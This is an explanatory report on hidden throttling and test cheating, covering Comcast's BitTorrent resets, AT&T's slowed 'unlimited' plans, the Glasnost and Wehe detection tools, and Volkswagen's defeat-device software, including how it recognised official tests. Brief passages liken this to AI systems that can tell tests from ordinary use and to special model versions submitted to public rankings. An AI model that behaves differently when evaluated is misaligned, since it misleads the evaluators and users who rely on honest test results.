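Comcast's word "delay" was partly fair. The company told the FCC that 20 per cent of the connections it ended could not resume uploading within a minute, which implies that most could. Someone downloading a popular file could also get it from other people. But if the only source of a rare file was a Comcast subscriber, the download could fail altogether. Jon Peha, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon whom the FCC quoted, pointed out that by Comcast's reasoning a telephone company could never block a call, only delay it, because the caller can always dial again.

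Comcast did have a congestion problem. Neighbours on a cable network share its capacity. In slides shown to internet engineers, Comcast (2008) traced the policy to complaints in 2005 and 2006 about internet phone calls, which suffer badly from delays. According to Next TV's *Comcast Provides FCC with Network-Management Info*, Comcast told the FCC that peer-to-peer programs often produced half to two-thirds of the data its subscribers uploaded.

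The resets were a crude remedy, though. The EFF left a connection idle for a day and then offered one person a 500-kilobyte file, and Comcast's system still interrupted the transfer. It did the same after the connection had uploaded about a thousand times as much data. A system aimed at heavy users should have treated the two cases differently.

Comcast also sold cable television and films on demand, and BitTorrent was becoming a way to distribute video. Princeton CITP's *Comcast and Net Neutrality*, a blog post from the time, argued that this gave Comcast a reason to make BitTorrent unreliable even on an uncongested network, but that an outsider could not tell whether Comcast had acted for that reason. Comcast may have wanted both to relieve congestion and to protect its video business. Its denials made the second motive more believable, since a company that is only relieving congestion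 has little reason to hide it.

### The FCC's order and its reversal

On 1 August 2008 the FCC voted three to two that Comcast had acted unreasonably. The majority assumed that relieving congestion was an important aim but found the resets badly suited to it. The resets hit people who used little data, happened even when the network was quiet, and spared people who used a lot of data through other kinds of program. The equipment also seemed to cover more than the congested neighbourhoods. Topolski had shown this with a counter that drops by one each time a packet passes through a router. In eighteen interrupted tests, the packets had already passed four routers and were on their way out of Comcast's network.

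The FCC suggested fairer alternatives, such as charging for heavy use or slowing the heaviest users regardless of which programs they ran. It also found that secrecy had made the harm worse, because subscribers blamed the file-sharing programs and could not compare Comcast with other providers. Comcast argued that its terms of use had always mentioned "speed and upstream and downstream rate limitations". The FCC replied that even the best-informed customer would not have inferred from this that Comcast was singling out peer-to-peer traffic. This is perhaps the clearest official statement in these cases that an accurate but general disclosure can be useless to customers.

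The order gave Comcast 30 days to tell the FCC what it had done and how it would stop by the end of the year, and to explain its replacement system to both the FCC and the public. If Comcast missed the 30-day deadline, it would automatically be ordered to suspend the resets. The FCC did not fine Comcast and declined to adopt a general disclosure rule for other providers. Comcast said it was "gratified" not to be fined and noted that it had already set the end-of-year deadline itself.

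The two dissenting commissioners accepted the criticism of Comcast's secrecy but objected to nearly everything else. McDowell (2008), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Robert M. McDowell*, argued that the FCC had no rules to enforce, had not investigated the facts itself, and was putting politicians in charge of engineering. Deborah Taylor Tate preferred mediation and noted that Comcast and BitTorrent's developer had already reached an agreement. But she wrote that Comcast's customer documents had not given adequate notice, and McDowell agreed that network operators should do more to explain their limits.

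McDowell's complaint about the evidence was weak by then, since Comcast had admitted the main facts in July. Two telecommunications lawyers, Glist and Seiver (2008), went further in *FCC Imposes New Government Constraints on Internet Network Management* and called the delays "trivial and imperceptible". That description is hard to reconcile with Topolski's failed uploads. But McDowell was right about the law, and he predicted that the order would not survive an appeal.

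In April 2010 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the FCC's order against Comcast. No statute expressly let the FCC regulate how internet providers managed their networks, so the FCC had relied on its power to take steps needed to carry out its other duties. Writing for the court in *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Tatel (2010) held that the FCC had not tied its order to any such duty, and that general statements of policy by Congress did not create one. The court did not decide whether Comcast's conduct was reasonable or whether the company should have told its customers.

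The reversal changed little for subscribers. Comcast had complied with the order while appealing and, as the EFF noted, had agreed to stop before the FCC ruled. Its new system temporarily lowered the priority of heavy users' traffic, whatever program they used. Next TV's *Comcast Spells Out How It Will Curb Internet Hogs* reports that in a trial in Colorado Springs the system affected an average of 22 out of 6,016 users a day, and that Comcast had traced no complaints to it in any trial market, despite publicising the trials widely. The lack of complaints suggests that Comcast could have managed congestion openly from the start, though it proves little about disclosure because so few people were affected. In 2011 Comcast also agreed to follow the FCC's open-internet principles until 2018 as a condition of buying NBC Universal, according to Benton Institute's *Comcast Throttles Peer-to-Peer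 Traffic*.

Subscribers had meanwhile sued Comcast for breach of contract and misleading advertising. They objected to claims that the service was "unfettered" and "the fastest Internet connection" (Next TV, *Comcast Settles Class-Action Suit Over Peer-To-Peer Delays*). Comcast settled in December 2009 but maintained that its practices had been appropriate. It agreed to pay up to $16 million in total, but no more than $16 to each person (Corbin, 2009, *Comcast Settles P2P Suit for $16 Million*).

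A judge gave final approval to Comcast's $16 million throttling settlement in June 2010. Tom's Hardware's *Comcast Subscribers Get $16 Each for P2P* (2010) reports that people could claim if they had used any of five file-sharing networks between April 2006 and December 2008. The fund could have paid at most a million people, while Comcast had more than 12 million residential internet customers. InfoWorld's *Judge approves $16M Comcast traffic throttling settlement* (2010) lists the usual price of a Comcast connection as $42.95 a month, so the maximum payment of $16 was worth about eleven days of service.

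### From a transparency rule to broadband labels

In December 2010, just over two years after declining to make a general disclosure rule, the FCC adopted one in its Open Internet Order. The rule required providers to publish accurate information about their network management, performance and commercial terms, in enough detail for consumers to make informed choices. The order also restricted blocking and discrimination, but those restrictions and the disclosure rule had very different later histories.

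| Date | Decision | Limits on blocking and slowing | Duty to disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | FCC's Open Internet Order | Introduced | Introduced |
| January 2014 | D.C. Circuit ruling | Struck down | Upheld |
| February 2015 | New FCC order | Restored and strengthened | Expanded |
| December 2017 | FCC repeal | Removed | Kept in revised form |
| April 2024 | New FCC order | Restored, but a court suspended them before they took effect | Kept |
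| January 2025 | Sixth Circuit ruling | Struck down | Labels stayed in force |

The limits depended on how the law classified internet access. In 2015 and 2024 the FCC classified it as a telecommunications service, like the telephone network, whose operators must serve all traffic on fair terms. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, ruled in January 2025 that it is an "information service", which the FCC may not regulate in that way. The disclosure duty did not depend on the stricter classification. The 2017 order also called broadband an information service, but it kept the duty and required providers to reveal any blocking or throttling. It repealed the bans on those practices and relied instead on disclosure and ordinary consumer and competition law.

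Disclosure also had more political support, as the two dissents in 2008 had suggested. In 2021 Congress ordered the FCC to require standard labels for broadband plans, similar to nutrition labels on food. The FCC wrote detailed rules in 2022, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Eases Broadband Label Rules* (2026). Large providers had to start displaying the labels in April 2024 and smaller ones that October.

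The FCC has since loosened the requirements. In 2025 it proposed dropping six of them, and Gomez (2026) recalls in *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez* that she dissented. On 22 July 2026 the FCC adopted a milder final version, *Empowering Broadband Consumers Through Transparency* (2026). It dropped some of the six requirements, changed others and kept one, according to the National Law Review (2026). Gomez was pleased that it addressed many of her concerns.

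The main changes to the broadband label rules took effect on 14 September 2026. Providers may now show a link or an icon at the point of sale instead of the full label, and they no longer have to publish label data in a machine-readable format (Lerman Senter, *Updated Broadband Label Rules Effective September 14, 2026*, 2026). Sales staff may now summarise the label over the telephone instead of having to read it out word for word (JSI, *FCC Updates Broadband Label Requirements*, 2026). The labels must still give typical speeds, latency (the delay before data arrives), data allowances, prices and contract terms (Broadband Breakfast, *FCC's Streamlined Broadband Label Rules Take Effect September 14*, 2026).

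Losing the machine-readable data may matter more than losing the icons, because researchers and comparison sites could use it to check many plans at once. A label would probably not have exposed Comcast. Its subscribers' connections ran at normal speed for almost everything except file-sharing, so the typical speed on a label could have been accurate. The 2022 label covers traffic management only by linking to the provider's policy. This is still a general disclosure, and subscribers get no notice when an upload fails.

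### AT&T's "unlimited" data

The FTC, whose deception test was described earlier, needed no special internet rule to act against the mobile operator AT&T. AT&T stopped selling unlimited data plans to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing customers keep theirs. In 2011 it began slowing those customers' connections for the rest of a billing period once they had used a certain amount of data, sometimes as little as two gigabytes.

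The FTC sued AT&T in October 2014, alleging that it had slowed data for at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times, often by 80 to 90 per cent, which made web browsing, maps and video difficult or impossible to use. AT&T called the lawsuit baseless and said it had been completely transparent and had told customers through notices on bills, a press release and a text message sent before it first slowed their data.

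AT&T gave its customers far more warning than Comcast had, but it sold them a plan called "unlimited" and kept renewing their contracts without adequately explaining the limit. The FTC alleged that this was deceptive and that slowing people who had signed up for unlimited data was unfair. A text message sent after customers had committed to a contract could help them understand why their phones were slow, but it came too late to inform the purchase, and customers who left early could face a cancellation fee.

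AT&T fought for years over whether the FTC could sue it. The FTC has no authority over common carriers, a legal category that includes telephone companies, and AT&T argued that its telephone business exempted the whole company. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 2016, but in February 2018 a larger panel of the same court ruled that the exemption covers only a company's common-carrier services. Mobile data was not one of them at the time of the alleged conduct. The Sixth Circuit's 2025 net neutrality ruling held that broadband is not a common-carrier service, which took power away from the FCC but left the FTC free to pursue providers that deceive their customers.

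AT&T settled in November 2019 for $60 million, which it used for partial refunds. It also agreed not to advertise the speed or amount of its mobile data, including as "unlimited", without disclosing any material restrictions prominently, rather than in fine print or behind a link. The money came to about $17 for each of 3.5 million customers, almost the same as the maximum payment in Comcast's class settlement. Ordinary deception law was effective largely because AT&T had made a clear promise. Comcast's advertising was vaguer, and a provider that promises very little can be hard to accuse of deception.

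### Testing a connection from outside

Topolski found the resets because he knew how to read packet logs. In 2008 researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany released Glasnost, a test that anyone could run in a web browser. It ran two transfers between the user's computer and one of the researchers' servers. The first imitated BitTorrent, and the second had the same size and timing but contained random data that no equipment would recognise as BitTorrent. If only the first was slow or failed, the provider was probably treating BitTorrent differently. Because the researchers controlled the server, they could also see when a user's computer received a reset that the server had not sent.

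Glasnost repeated both transfers because an ordinary burst of traffic could slow one of them by chance. Within about two years, more than 350,000 people had used it, on over 5,800 providers' networks. In the Comcast case, the FCC cited Glasnost results showing that Comcast had ended between 20 and 80 per cent of peer-to-peer uploads, depending on the time of day. That is well above the 10 per cent Comcast admitted, although people who suspected a problem were probably more likely to run the test. Topolski's results were steady over the day, possibly because Comcast's system responded to the number of uploads in an area, which may have varied less in his area than in some others.

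Wehe, an app developed by David Choffnes and colleagues at Northeastern University in Boston, applies the same idea to phones. It replays a recording of real traffic from a service such as YouTube or Netflix, then replays it with the contents scrambled, and compares the speeds. It uses real traffic because providers' equipment often identifies a video service from a few readable details at the start of a connection, such as the website's name. Tests of AI services face a similar problem, because a company may be able to tell a test from ordinary use.

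In 2019 Fangfan Li, Choffnes and colleagues published *A Large-Scale Analysis of Deployed Traffic Differentiation Practices*, which analyzed about a year of Wehe results from 1,045,413 tests by 126,249 users on 2,735 providers' networks. A single test can mislead, so the researchers pooled results from many users of the same provider and looked for speeds that clustered around a fixed limit, much as Poole had done with iPhone scores. They identified 30 providers in seven countries that treated some services differently.

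Most of the large American mobile operators slowed traffic, mainly video, at all hours, including the middle of the night, so congestion could not explain it. They also slowed some video services more than others. AT&T slowed YouTube in about 74 per cent of tests and Netflix in about 70 per cent, but did not slow Amazon's video service. T-Mobile slowed Amazon's in about half of tests and rarely slowed Vimeo, a smaller video site. The differences may have come from equipment that failed to recognise some services, and Wehe, the app used for the tests, cannot show whether a provider meant to favour anyone.

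Wehe also misses limits that apply equally to all traffic, because both replays are then equally slow. It would not have caught AT&T slowing everything on an "unlimited" phone plan. For video, however, it gave subscribers information that their contracts often lacked. Operators commonly disclosed that a plan included only lower-resolution video, but a customer who read that would still not know that Netflix might look worse than Amazon on the same phone.

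## Volkswagen's emissions defeat devices

On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using software to cheat in emissions tests of its diesel cars. The software detected when a car was being tested. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen said within days that the problem affected about 11 million cars worldwide.

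American rules define a defeat device as one that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect. They allow exceptions, such as when the device protects the vehicle from damage or an accident. European rules are similar, and carmakers have spent much of the past decade arguing about how broadly the exceptions apply.

### Why clean exhaust was expensive

Nitrogen oxides (NOx) are gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. Diesel engines produce more NOx and soot than petrol engines. Engineers know several ways to reduce NOx, but each has a drawback.

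| Method | How it works | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaust gas recirculation | Feeds some of the exhaust back into the engine, so that less NOx forms | More soot |
| Lean NOx trap | Stores NOx for 30 to 300 seconds, after which the engine runs on a richer fuel mixture for 2 to 10 seconds to clear the trap | More fuel and more soot |
| Selective catalytic reduction | Sprays urea into the exhaust, which converts the NOx | A more complicated system, and a fluid that somebody has to refill |

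Extra soot fills the particulate filter. The engine has to burn the filter clean about every 500 kilometres, and the filter eventually wears out. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filters would last only 50,000 miles at normal load, although the company had to meet a 120,000-mile standard. Running the NOx controls fully on every journey would have worn the filters out even faster.

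In a slide presentation, Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the engineers who measured the cars' emissions, described the challenge as meeting emissions limits while keeping down running costs, engine costs and warranty claims. The American NOx limit was about a quarter of the European one at the time. Volkswagen's software let the cars meet the American limit in the laboratory while keeping the savings on the road.

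### How the software recognised a test

Regulators test a car on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. A driver follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American schedule covers 11.04 miles in 1,877 seconds, or about 31 minutes. Publishing the schedule makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also lets manufacturers know exactly what a test looks like.

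The most detailed public account of the software dates from 2017. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, took apart the code that runs the cars' engine control units, which are small computers made by the German supplier Bosch. They obtained copies of the code from Volkswagen's website for repair shops and from car enthusiasts who modify engines, and the enthusiasts also had Bosch's technical documents. The test detector appeared in those documents under the name "customer-specific acoustic condition". It worked roughly as follows:

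1. When the engine started, the software checked the air pressure and the temperature of the coolant, fuel and oil. The permitted ranges were so wide that almost any start qualified, and the engine began in its clean mode.
2. Once the car passed a set speed, the software compared the time elapsed with the distance covered. It stored several profiles, most of them matching known tests, each with an upper and a lower limit on how far the car should have travelled at any moment.
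3. If the car went outside the limits of one profile, the software ruled that profile out for the rest of the journey.
4. When it had ruled out every profile, it switched the engine to its road mode.

If a commuter joins a motorway and covers 20 miles in the first 31 minutes of a trip, the car has gone nearly twice as far as it would in the main American test, so it cannot be running that test. Once its distance over time has also ruled out the other test profiles, the engine changes mode without the driver noticing.

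Volkswagen's detector treated every journey as a test until it detected otherwise, so a car might run clean for a few unnecessary minutes but was unlikely to pollute during an inspection. General Motors had used the same principle in Cadillacs from 1991 to 1995. Official tests took place with the air conditioning off, so the cars treated its use as a sign of ordinary driving and changed the fuel mixture, which raised carbon monoxide above the limit. General Motors paid an $11 million fine and recalled the cars.

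Volkswagen's defeat device grew more elaborate over the years. The first distance checks that Contag and colleagues found date from May 2007. Early versions had five test profiles, versions from 2009 had seven, and one for the Passat from December 2014 had ten. Some of the later profiles had very loose limits, and one matched ten official tests. Many ordinary trips would have stayed within them, so the software also checked the steering angle. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from centre for about a second, the software ruled the profile out, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

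The researchers then wrote a program to search for the detector. It flagged 406 of the more than 900 code versions they analysed, and 333 of those had at least one profile switched on. In 247, the team confirmed that the detector changed the settings for exhaust recirculation. This kind of code analysis can show that a car behaves differently under test, but not how much it pollutes on the road.

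Bosch wrote the code, and the carmakers chose the settings. Contag and colleagues found no sign that carmakers wrote any of the code themselves. German prosecutors fined Bosch €90 million in 2019 for failing to supervise its staff properly.

The team also found a much cruder device in the Fiat 500X. For the first 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine started, the car could clean its NOx trap on a schedule labelled for official approval. It then switched to a separate schedule for "real driving". The European laboratory test lasted about 20 minutes, so it ended before the switch. Fiat Chrysler had stated in 2016 that its diesels could not detect a test, but this was only technically true, because a timer that outlasted the test did not need to detect it.

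### Three cars on Californian roads

Engineers at West Virginia University exposed the gap between laboratory and road emissions without seeing any of the cars' software. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted road measurements of European-brand diesels sold in America. European Commission researchers had already found that diesel cars in Europe exceeded their NOx limits by an average of four to seven times on the road. The university proposed a budget of about $193,662 and received $69,387, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

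In May 2014, Thompson, Carder and colleagues published *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, which described tests of three cars, two rented and one obtained from a private owner. They scanned each car for faults and found none. They then fitted it with a portable emissions measurement system, which samples the exhaust while the car is moving, and drove it over five routes: a motorway into Los Angeles, a mountain road to Mount Baldy, and the city streets of Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco.

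The WVU researchers did not name the makes of the cars they tested. After the scandal broke, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two dirtiest cars as Volkswagens.

| Car | NOx control | NOx on the road | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | Lean NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
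| B (Volkswagen) | Urea system | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| C (another make) | Urea system | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Hills, traffic and the weight of the test equipment could explain some of the difference. But the road tests started with warm engines, which should have made the exhaust cleaner than in a laboratory test that starts cold. The team had also checked the portable system's accuracy against laboratory instruments. A diesel could meet the limit in most kinds of driving, as Car C did.

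The team drove Car B, one of the Volkswagens, about 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. Its emissions averaged six times the limit but fell below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. The hardware could evidently clean the exhaust, at least in easy conditions.

Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and they warned against drawing general conclusions from three cars. Their most important decision was to test the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. Korean phone owners later did something similar when they renamed a benchmark app and saw its score fall. It also helped that the laboratory tests took place at a test centre of the California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's pollution regulator, because CARB then knew that the cars had passed.

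### Sixteen months of explanations

CARB and the EPA asked Volkswagen about the results. For more than a year, the company blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions. In December 2014 it recalled nearly 500,000 American cars for a software update that it said would solve the problem.

In its guilty plea, Volkswagen admitted that its engineers had improved the software that detected emissions tests. Some cars had suffered hardware failures, and the engineers suspected that the cars were spending too much time in test mode, which put extra stress on the exhaust system. They added a steering check so that cars would leave test mode more reliably, and used software updates to install the improved defeat device in cars already on the road. Employees told regulators and customers that the updates were meant to fix durability and emissions problems.

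CARB began testing repaired cars in May 2015 and found that the recall had made little difference. Its engineers then ran one section of the standard test schedule over and over, and NOx kept rising even though the catalyst was hot enough to work. None of Volkswagen's explanations accounted for the increase.

The regulators finally made clear that they would not certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the results. Without certificates, Volkswagen could not sell the cars in the United States. On 3 September 2015 it admitted that the cars contained a defeat device. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* credits the West Virginia study with prompting the investigation. But Volkswagen had not admitted to the device during sixteen months of mounting evidence, and did so soon after the regulators threatened its sales for the next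 year.

The EPA's formal notice, published on 18 September, covered four-cylinder diesels from model years 2009 to 2015, as CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* records. On 2 November the EPA made similar allegations about larger engines in some Volkswagen, Audi and Porsche models. Volkswagen, whose chief executive had already resigned over the first deception, denied the new allegations. But less than three weeks later its officials told the agency that the problem extended to all of its 3.0-litre diesels, according to EPA's *All 3.0-Liter Diesel Engine Vehicles Affected* (2015).

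### Harm to people who had not bought the cars

Apple's throttling slowed its customers' phones and Comcast's made its customers' uploads fail, but Volkswagen's hidden setting gave car owners some benefit by reducing wear on expensive parts and, in some cases, fuel use. Most of the harm fell on people who breathed the exhaust, many of whom had never owned a Volkswagen.

Estimates of deaths from excess diesel emissions cover vehicles of all makes, so they should not be attributed to Volkswagen alone. A 2017 *Nature* study attributed about 11,400 deaths in the European Union in 2015 to diesel NOx above the legal limits, according to the Climate and Clean Air Coalition. Cars and other light vehicles accounted for six in ten of those deaths. The study attributed about 1,100 deaths to excess diesel NOx in the United States, where the ICCT noted that heavy vehicles did ten times as much damage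 as light ones.

Volkswagen deceived its buyers too. It had advertised the cars as "clean diesel", and the FTC sued it in March 2016 under the same ban on deceptive practices that it used against AT&T. People who paid extra for a cleaner car could not check whether they had received one.

Notifying drivers when the emission controls were turned down would not have been enough, because a dashboard light would not have protected a cyclist behind the car. When a hidden reduction harms people other than the user, the user's consent does not justify it, and the law has to limit the harm itself.

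Limits of that kind depend on honest tests. Volkswagen cheated on the official test that governments used to decide whether a car could be sold. Samsung's exemption for benchmark apps misled reviewers and their readers, and AI companies have been criticized for a similar practice, submitting special versions of their models to public rankings. Reading more reviews would hardly have protected Volkswagen's customers, because the government's own certificate was wrong.

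### What Volkswagen paid in the United States

In June 2016 Volkswagen agreed to a civil settlement worth up to $14.7 billion for its 2.0-litre cars:

- up to $10.03 billion to buy back or repair the cars and compensate their owners;
- $2.7 billion for projects that reduce NOx from other sources;
- $2 billion for electric-car charging and other measures to promote cars without exhaust emissions.

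Owners could sell their cars back at their pre-scandal value, or keep them and have them repaired once regulators approved a fix. Either way, they also received cash, usually between $5,100 and $10,000. The buyback price protected them from the fall in resale values that followed the news. A separate settlement covered cars with the larger engines.

In its final report on the programme in 2020, the FTC found that Volkswagen had paid owners more than $9.5 billion. About 86 per cent of those who completed a claim gave the car back or ended their lease early. They had reasons besides distrust to do so, because the price was good and for many months no approved repair existed.

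Volkswagen pleaded guilty in 2017 to conspiracy, obstruction of justice and importing goods using false statements. The obstruction charge arose because employees destroyed documents as the investigation approached. The company paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion in civil penalties, and accepted an independent monitor for three years.

These sums are far larger than what Apple and Comcast paid. One reason is that the US Clean Air Act allowed a penalty of up to $37,500 per car, so Volkswagen in theory faced up to about $18 billion in penalties for its 2.0-litre models alone. Consumer law rarely sets a fixed penalty for each deceived customer. The regulators could also block new sales and prove that the company had lied to them.

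By May 2025, Volkswagen had put the total cost of the scandal at more than €30 billion, according to Connor's (2025) Deutsche Welle article, *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal*.

### Prosecutions of managers

American courts sentenced two Volkswagen employees to prison in 2017. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, received 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who had managed the company's dealings with American environmental regulators, received seven years.

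German prosecutions took longer and mostly ended in lighter sentences. Rupert Stadler, a former head of Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, confessed in a Munich court in 2023 and received a suspended sentence and a €1.1 million fine. On 26 May 2025, after a trial of almost four years, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud.

| Former post | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Head of diesel engine development | Four years and six months in prison |
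| Head of drive electronics | Two years and seven months in prison |
| Head of a department for diesel emissions control | One year and ten months, suspended |
| Head of development for the Volkswagen brand | One year and three months, suspended |

The most senior of the four convicted managers received the shortest sentence. All four could still appeal, and proceedings against another 31 defendants remained open in Braunschweig, according to Daily Sabah's *Four ex-VW managers convicted of fraud in 'Dieselgate' scandal*. Martin Winterkorn, chief executive at the time of the scandal, was due to stand trial with them, but the court separated his case because of his health. Prosecutors allege that he knew of the software by May 2014, and he denies responsibility. As of May 2025, it was unclear whether his trial would resume.

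Volkswagen also sought money from its former leaders. In 2021 it agreed to settle its claims against Stadler, the former Audi chief, for €4.1 million, although Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) puts the damage attributed to him at about €300 million. Shareholders voted for the deal, but in October 2026 an appeal court in Celle ruled their approval invalid, as ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026) reported.

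### Remedies for European owners

Volkswagen treated its European customers much less generously than its American ones. It recalled about 8.5 million cars in the European Union, mostly for a software update, but offered no general buyback or compensation. It argued that the software was not illegal under European law. Most owners had no equivalent of the American class action, so they had to sue or join a group claim.

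| Place | What owners obtained |
|---|---|
| United States, 2016 | A buyback at the pre-scandal value or a repair, plus cash that was usually between $5,100 and $10,000 |
| Germany, group settlement, 2020 | €1,350 to €6,257 each, from up to €830 million offered to about 260,000 owners |
| Germany, individual lawsuits, from 2020 | The right to return the car for the purchase price, less a deduction for use |
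| England and Wales, 2022 | £193 million shared by about 91,000 owners, or roughly £2,100 each |

In May 2020, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that Volkswagen had deliberately and unethically harmed its customers, which gave German owners the right to return their cars for a refund. Because the refund was reduced according to how far the car had been driven, owners with low mileage could recover a good deal, while those with high mileage might get almost nothing.

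Other manufacturers' cars also polluted more on the road than in official tests. After the scandal, the British, German and French governments tested almost 150 diesel models, and about 90 per cent exceeded the NOx limit, by a factor of more than six on average, according to an article from the University of Michigan. The manufacturers generally did not deny that their cars reduced emissions control in some conditions, such as cold weather, but claimed that the exception for protecting the engine allowed this. In December 2020, the European Court of Justice held that reducing ordinary engine wear was not enough to qualify for that exception.

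England's High Court has since been more sympathetic to carmakers. About 1.6 million people are suing various manufacturers, and the court examined 20 sample vehicles made by Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Nissan, Renault, Peugeot and Citroën. On 10 July 2026 the judge, Sara Cockerill, rejected most of the main allegations. She held that a defeat device must have an intentional or impermissible purpose of making emissions controls work differently when they detect a test (Claims Journal, *Carmakers Broadly Win Round One in Massive UK Suits Over Diesel Emissions*, 2026).

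The claimants' lawyers said that the judge's definition of a defeat device was much narrower than the law elsewhere in Europe and that they might appeal. The ruling will also apply to about 800,000 similar claims against other manufacturers. The court scheduled a further trial for October 2026 to decide whether any claimants were entitled to damages. Volkswagen's software would probably have met even the judge's narrow definition, since its stored profiles had little purpose except to recognise tests. Software that responds to temperature is harder to classify, because it may both save the manufacturer money and protect the engine.

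### How emissions testing changed

A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA warned all carmakers in writing that it was adding checks for defeat devices to its own tests, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reported. The agency could now vary the conditions and the driving schedule. CARB's engineers had already shown that varying the test was useful by repeating one section of the standard version.

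The European Union made a larger change by requiring new car models, from September 2017, to pass a test on public roads with portable equipment like that used in California. It extended the requirement to all new cars in 2019. A European Commission group was already drafting such a test before the scandal, according to a study of 15 diesel cars by ICCT (2014), but the scandal added pressure to finish the work. The first version let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for NOx, which the EU later reduced to 1.43 times.

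European authorities must also test cars that are already on the market. Since September 2020, each country has had to check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there, and the European Commission can order its own tests and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle. Previously, a manufacturer could submit a carefully prepared car for approval and had little reason to worry about the cars it sold afterwards.

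Road tests make cheating harder but do not rule it out. The rules specify how long a trip should last and how much of it should be in towns or on motorways, so software might in principle recognise the pattern. Authorities therefore need some tests that the manufacturer cannot predict. *Catching Defeat Devices*, an ICCT white paper by Bernard, German and colleagues (2019), proposed systematic vehicle testing to find suspicious emission-control strategies.

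Since 2016, manufacturers in the EU have also had to declare any software that changes how the emission controls work and explain why the car needs it. American rules already required this (ICCT, 2016). Manufacturers applying for approval there had to list every such device, justify it and state which measurements, such as temperature or speed, it responded to.

That American rule had always required Volkswagen to disclose the defeat device, but the company left it off its list. The rule still had some value, because the omission let the EPA allege a second violation, that the cars on sale did not match the ones it had approved. But the agency discovered the omission only after others had measured the exhaust.

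## How buyers treated Volkswagen and its rivals afterwards

Volkswagen delivered about 10.3 million vehicles in 2016, its first full year after the scandal, and overtook Toyota as the world's largest carmaker. The same year, it ranked last of 100 companies in the Harris Poll's survey of corporate reputations in the United States, after its score fell about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Economists who studied particular countries and kinds of car found that many buyers did turn away from Volkswagen, and some from its German rivals too.

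### Lost sales at BMW and Mercedes-Benz

The largest estimate concerns companies that had no part in Volkswagen's fraud. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Bachmann, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) studied American sales of BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Smart, a small-car brand owned by Mercedes-Benz's parent company. They estimated that the scandal lowered the value buyers placed on these makers' vehicles by an average of $2,057 and cut their annual sales by 34.6 per cent.

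One of their methods, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in other makers' sales from the change in the German makers' sales, the same calculation as for the vacuum cleaner's resale price. If a disappointed Volkswagen customer buys a Toyota, that raises the other makers' sales and makes BMW's relative loss look bigger than it is.

To account for such switching, the researchers also built a model of what car buyers want and used it to separate three effects. Some buyers thought less of all German carmakers, some gave up on diesel whatever the brand, and some left Volkswagen for a rival such as BMW. The first two effects reduce BMW's sales and the third increases them. In an earlier version of the study, Bachmann and colleagues estimated that the German rivals lost sales of about 105,000 vehicles worth $5.2 billion, even after counting the customers they gained from Volkswagen,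 and attributed most of the loss to damaged reputation.

The estimated loss of 34.6 per cent is the gap between actual sales and the sales that the model predicts without a scandal. Actual sales fell by much less: BMW's American sales fell by about a tenth in 2016, and Mercedes-Benz's hardly changed. Because the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions, the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

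The effect may also have been limited to the United States. Kuo and Shu (2021), in *The Impact of Volkswagen Dieselgate on the Taiwanese Automotive Market*, found no loss of new-car sales at BMW or Mercedes-Benz in Taiwan. They suggest that a strong reputation better protects a brand from another brand's scandal. Koecher, in *'Made in Germany'*, a master's thesis, reports that Mercedes, BMW, Opel and Smart all suffered in Germany, while Seat and Skoda may have gained. Seat and Skoda belong to Volkswagen and sold cars with the same software, but Seat is a Spanish brand and Skoda a Czech one. A single thesis is weak evidence, but if it is right, some buyers who avoided German brands still bought cars with the manipulated software.

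### What happened to used Volkswagens

Used-car prices reflect what buyers think more directly, because the manufacturer does not set them. Three studies compared Volkswagens with other makes before and after September 2015. Strittmatter and Lechner (2019), in *Sorting on the Used-Car Market After the Volkswagen Emission Scandal*, collected 1.1 million German adverts. Ater and Yoseph (2018), in *The Impact of Environmental Fraud on the Used Car Market*, combined Israeli government records of 60,900 sales with 11,648 adverts from a classifieds website. Che, Katayama and Lee (2023), in *Product-Harm Crises and Spillover Effects*, used 49,497 completed car auctions on eBay in the United States.

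| Study | Volkswagens examined | Effect on prices | Effect on numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strittmatter and Lechner, Germany | Diesels of the generation with the defeat device | Asking prices €258 to €611 lower in months two to seven | More on offer, with the diesel share of adverts up by as much as 3.8 percentage points |
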